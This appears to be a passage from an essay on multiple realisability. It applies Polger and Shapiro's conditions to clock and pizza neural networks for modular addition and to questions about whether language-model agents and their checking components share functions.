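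William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the case for multiple realisability relies on coarse descriptions of minds and detailed descriptions of brains. "Hungry" is loose enough to fit both a person and an octopus, but an equally loose description of their brains might also fit both. If we describe the brains in detail, we should describe the hunger in detail too, and then we would probably find that the two creatures are in different mental states. Bechtel and Mundale added that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by their function.

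McGrath and Russin answer that this strategy works less well for artificial networks. If we say that a network has a prefrontal cortex because something in it controls other processes, as the human prefrontal cortex does, we are using "prefrontal cortex" to name a functional role that both cells and software could fill. Mental states would then be identical to brain states only because "brain state" had become a functional term.

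Bechtel and Mundale also argued that mental states don't have many realisers, because if they did, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology, and it is plainly relevant. The chess example undermines this argument too, because someone can learn about a game from one set of pieces even if many other sets exist.

Their point about detail still holds despite these replies. A case doesn't count as multiple realisation just because someone describes the function loosely and the parts in detail.

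### Can one law cover very different realisers?

In 1992, Jaegwon Kim accepted that mental kinds have different physical realisers and argued that this causes trouble for psychology. His example was jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade anyone had tested were jadeite, the tests would provide no evidence about nephrite, so they wouldn't support a law about jade. Likewise, if pain in people and pain in Martians were as different as the two minerals, experiments on people wouldn't support a general law of pain. Kim expected psychology to split into separate sciences for different kinds of creature.

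Fodor replied in 1997 that jade is just two minerals grouped under one name, whereas pain is a single kind that can be realised in many ways. He also considered it an observed fact that sciences such as psychology find reliable generalisations that hold across very different physical things.

Suppose 20% of the bridge agent's drafts are wrong and its check misses 30% of the wrong ones. Then 6% of all drafts are wrong but pass. Multiplying the two rates works whether the check is a few lines of code or a second model call. The 30% miss rate, however, comes from one realiser, so an engineer who replaces that realiser has to measure the rate again.

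Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that purported cases of multiple realisation face a dilemma. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ only in ways that hardly matter to pulling corks, so they are not two ways of doing it. If two devices do differ in ways that matter, we may be able to say nothing about both except that they remove corks, which we already knew.

But some laws that cover very different realisers are informative. One such law applies to any procedure that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time. Ten different items can come in 3,628,800 orders, and a comparison has only two outcomes, so it can't be guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining orders. Since 2²¹ is less than 3,628,800, no such procedure is guaranteed to sort ten items in 21 comparisons. This holds for a person sorting cards and for every program that sorts this way. Shapiro could object that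 this is a mathematical theorem and not an empirical law, but nobody could work it out just from knowing what "sort" means.

### Conditions for a genuine case

Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned these worries into a test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). In simpler words than theirs, two things are a genuine case of multiple realisation if they meet four conditions:

1. One scientific classification puts them in the same kind.
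2. Another puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that make them the same in the first.
4. The difference between them is more than the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

The steel and aluminium corkscrews fail the third condition, because their metal is not what makes them corkscrews. The fourth condition matters when a difference in parts produces a corresponding difference in function. If two people's eyes contain slightly different pigments and they also match colours slightly differently, their eyes are not two ways of doing exactly the same thing.

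People can still disagree about simple cases. A waiter's corkscrew has one lever, while a winged corkscrew has two levers with gears. Shapiro treats these as different ways of removing a cork. In 2015, Gualtiero Piccinini counted them as the same mechanism because both drive a screw into the cork and pull it out. People applying the test must state which classifications they are using, but they still have to choose the classifications themselves.

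Polger and Shapiro concluded that genuine cases of multiple realisation are much rarer in psychology than philosophers had assumed. They favour a modest theory on which many mental kinds are brain kinds, and they put the burden of proof on those who disagree. Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett, among others, hold that compensating differences between parts, where one change makes up for another, are enough for multiple realisation.

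### Detailed functions allow fewer realisers

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Rosa Cao (2022) argues that functions themselves restrict what can carry them out. Philosophers usually illustrate multiple realisability with simple, single-purpose functions such as catching mice. The brain's functions are more complicated, and evolution has tangled the brain's handling of information with its metabolism.

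In a familiar thought experiment, surgeons replace someone's brain cells one by one with chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs. Pylyshyn suggested in 1980 that the person would probably go on speaking as before. This is harder to believe because neurons do more than fire or stay silent. They also respond to chemicals that diffuse between cells, change their own future responses, and interact with other cells called astrocytes. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, is also a signal between them. A replacement chip would have to reproduce all of these effects at the right speed. Cao points out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, so a replacement that is possible in theory may be impossible under the actual laws of nature.

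Her argument doesn't depend on living matter being special. A brain's colour isn't one of its functions, but there may be no set of green materials that could do everything a brain does. If so, a green brain with the same functions is impossible. A silicon brain might be impossible for the same reason.

One possible reply is that most of this chemistry belongs to the realiser and not to the function. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta accepts that living cells are crucial to how the nervous system works, but thinks that its functions may be patterns that persist while the cells change, as a tornado keeps its shape while air moves through it. Cao agrees that descriptions of such patterns would be useful for explanation, but the two may disagree about whether descriptions that fit many realisers are likely to exist. The dispute depends on how much detail belongs in the description of the function.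 A description that includes every chemical effect will fit almost nothing except a brain, while one that includes too little detail will fit far too many things, as Putnam's later example of the rock showed.

Cao's doubts concern the whole collection of states that make up an ordinary mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer properties matter there. She counts some neural networks that recognise images or speech as relatively successful alternative realisations. The functions that engineers usually want to match to an agent's parts, such as comparing a date with a page, are narrower still.

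Her argument also rules out the common inference that a function must have many possible realisers because its output can take different forms. A chess program can display its move on a screen or speak it aloud, but this doesn't show that different processes could have chosen the move.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small neural networks are better than brains for applying Polger and Shapiro's conditions, because researchers can examine every weight. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12. For each pair of inputs, a network scored every possible answer and chose the one with the highest score.

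Both main procedures the paper describes start by placing the numbers around a circle. In the "clock" procedure, which other researchers had already found, the network adds the two numbers' angles. In the "pizza" procedure, it finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. It then doubles that point's angle, measured from the centre, to get the angle of the answer.

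On a 12-hour clock, with 12 o'clock at 0° and each hour worth 30°, the procedures work like this:

| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 | 390°, or 30° | 195°, doubled to 30° | 0.71 | 1 |
| 10 + 3 | 390°, or 30° | 15°, doubled to 30° | 0.26 | 1 |
| 10 + 4 | 420°, or 60° | None | 0 | 2 |
| 11 + 5 | 480°, or 120° | None | 0 | 4 |

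The last two rows show the weakness of the pizza procedure. When the inputs are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre and contains no information about the answer. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

The difference also appears in the formulas for the scores. If the inputs are *a* and *b*, the score for a possible answer *c* is

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

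pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *w* is the angle by which a number's position on the circle changes when the number increases by one. Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer, but the extra factor in the pizza formula makes the score small when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite. The clock procedure has to multiply coordinates of the two inputs, whereas the pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which are easier for the ordinary layers of such a network to compute.

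The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

They used several tests to tell the procedures apart. One measured whether a small change in the first input's position affected a score in the same way as a small change in the second's. The similarity was 99% in their typical pizza network and 33% in their typical clock network. After isolating a circle in the pizza network, they also found that the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

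The procedure a network learned depended on its design. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, use attention to adjust how much one part of the input affects another. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock procedure, while those with weak attention tended to learn the pizza procedure, and some may have combined the two. Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy.

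### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. An abstract algorithm, in the paper's sense, is a general strategy that leaves some details open. For example, a program can search a road network by visiting all the neighbours of a starting point, then all of their neighbours. The strategy is the same whether the program stores its list of places as a queue or in some other way.

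Their algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose an unknown number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

The number 59 is prime, so it doesn't divide into such exact groups. Instead, each neuron responds when the answer is in a certain neighbourhood on one of the circles. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle may be far apart on another, so a few circles together leave only one good candidate. Under McCracken and colleagues' formula, for 59 numbers, five randomly chosen circles are enough to give the right answer at least a 90% chance of beating every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. For 590 numbers,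 seven circles are enough. They found that the number of circles grew slowly, as predicted, in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

However, the formula is an idealisation, because it adds up clock-type scores and leaves out the factor that weakens the pizza network's scores for nearly opposite inputs.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar unification in geometric terms. Two input angles determine a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the answer is a point on a circle. The paper hypothesises that the different networks approximate the same map from the torus to the circle, through different intermediate representations. This hypothesis is not very informative, because the map is little more than modular addition written in terms of angles. McCracken's algorithm is more informative, because a network could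 add correctly without using neighbourhoods on several circles.

There are also networks other than clocks and pizzas to explain. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged their numbers in circles. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

Polger and Shapiro's conditions help to show what is at stake in this disagreement. If the shared function is getting the right sum, clock and pizza networks appear to be a genuine case:

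| Condition | Clock and pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Same kind in one classification | Both add correctly modulo 59. |
| Different kinds in another | One multiplies coordinates, while the other finds a midpoint and uses absolute values. |
| The difference is relevant to what they share | These operations are how each network gets the sum. |
| More than ordinary variation within the kind | Both reach 100% accuracy, so the difference in procedure doesn't correspond to a difference in success. |

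The last row depends on what counts as the function. If the function includes giving equally confident answers to every sum, the two networks don't have exactly the same function, because the pizza network is less confident when the two inputs are nearly opposite.

The second row depends on how one classifies procedures. If McCracken's algorithm is the right one, both networks add in the same way at that level. They are then two ways of carrying out one algorithm, as McCracken and colleagues describe them, rather than two algorithms for one task. Unifying the networks in this way moves multiple realisation from the step between task and algorithm to the step between algorithm and circuit.

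All the networks are software that could run on the same chip, so they are evidence about whether similar parts can do the same job when organised differently, not about whether different materials can.

### What philosophers conclude about current AI

Philosophers who have applied these ideas to current AI reach different conclusions, partly because they ask about different functions. McGrath and Russin consider particular abilities, such as recognising speech, identifying objects and processing grammar. They think deep networks are the most plausible artificial realisations of these human abilities so far, partly because the networks' internal states help predict human brain activity. But they don't claim to have demonstrated a case of multiple realisation. A demonstration would require more than equal success at a task, since even with the modular-addition networks, equal success left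 open whether two networks used the same procedure.

*Aliens, Octopuses, and Robots, Again* sets a much higher standard. It continues the sceptical line of Polger and Shapiro's book and argues that large language models should not change anyone's mind about multiple realisability. Its reason is that having any one mental capacity is supposed to require many others that work together as a psychological theory describes, and language models do not yet realise such a theory as a whole. Philosophers had expected fluent machines since the 1960s, so they never treated fluency as enough.

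This is a reasonable standard for saying that a machine has beliefs, because a belief usually affects what someone wants, infers and does. But it would be too strict for the bridge agent's check, which can compare a date with a page even if the agent has no psychology.

*Beyond computational equivalence* (Palminteri and Wu, 2026) is about consciousness rather than agency, but it raises a general question about evidence. Many researchers would call a machine conscious only if it carried out the same computations that make people conscious. Palminteri and Wu accept that finding the same computations could be enough to show that a machine is conscious, but they do not accept that it is necessary. Researchers do not yet agree on which computations to look for, or understand language models well enough to find them. Palminteri and Wu propose inferring a machine's hidden processes from its behaviour,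 as psychologists do with people.

Palminteri and Wu express this with Bayes' theorem. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance that a system is conscious, and that 90% of conscious systems can hold a fluent conversation. If only one unconscious system in a thousand could do so, a fluent system would have about a 90% chance of being conscious. If training makes 90% of unconscious systems fluent too, the chance stays at 1%. Palminteri and Wu think current language models are very likely not conscious, and they recommend tests that training would not teach a model to pass.

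The same approach can work for simpler functions if the record of behaviour is detailed enough. Clock and pizza networks give identical final answers, but Zhong and colleagues could usually tell them apart by how each network's score for the right answer varied with the distance between the inputs. Examining the networks' internal states then helped to confirm the difference.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, doubt that language models are agents at all. They acknowledge that if having a mind is a matter of processing representations, as many functionalists hold, language models can easily count as agents. But they favour an enactive account, which starts from how living things maintain themselves, and which sets three conditions:

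- **Individuality.** The system produces or sustains itself and distinguishes itself from its environment.
- **Normativity.** Things can go well or badly for the system by standards that come from its own activity.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its interaction with the environment and regulates it by those standards.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to survive, and it controls its own swimming. A language model doesn't maintain itself, its developers choose the measure of success that shapes its training, and it acts only after receiving a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that scaffolds with memory, tools and repeated model calls bring a system closer to meeting the third condition, but not the other two.

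Some of their evidence is out of date. They write that a model never realises its mistakes unless prompted, but in tests by Fan and colleagues, the stronger coding models checked their own changes more often than they needed to. Their main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because an agent that checks its work without being asked may still be using a standard someone else gave it.

Their conditions don't rule out a realiser because of its material. They think a network of habits can sustain an agent in the required sense, as a metabolism can, so an artificial system might conceivably qualify. They dispute how the role is described. Someone who uses the word "agent" more broadly can accept everything they say about language models and still call the bridge agent an agent.

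### What follows for matching roles to parts

Multiple realisability is a reason not to assume that a function has the same realiser in every agent. For example, either a scaffold or a model could do the bridge agent's planning, and planning can move from one to the other when someone installs a stronger model. But an engineer can't infer from multiple realisability which part does the planning in a particular agent, or whether that agent plans at all. Finding out takes the kind of evidence that Zhong and colleagues collected, such as interventions and detailed records of outputs.

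We also cannot say whether two agents share a function until someone specifies the function. For example, one version of the bridge agent might compare years in code, while another might make a second call to the model that wrote the draft.

| What "checking" has to include | Date comparison in code | Second call to the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting some wrong drafts | Yes | Yes |
| Looking at every claim in the draft | No | Yes, if it follows its instructions |
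| Giving the same verdict whenever the draft and page are the same | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Being unlikely to repeat the drafter's mistakes | Yes, for years | No |

On the loosest specification, the two agents share a function but realise it with different parts. On each of the others, only one agent has the function. Polger and Shapiro's fourth condition is useful here because it focuses on whether a difference in the parts also changes the job they do.

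Having a purpose in mind gives someone a reason to choose one specification over another. An engineer who wants to replace the model call with the cheaper date comparison needs to know what the rest of the agent and its users rely on the check to do. The replacement preserves the function if they rely on the check only to catch wrong years, but not if they also rely on it to catch the wrong designer's name.
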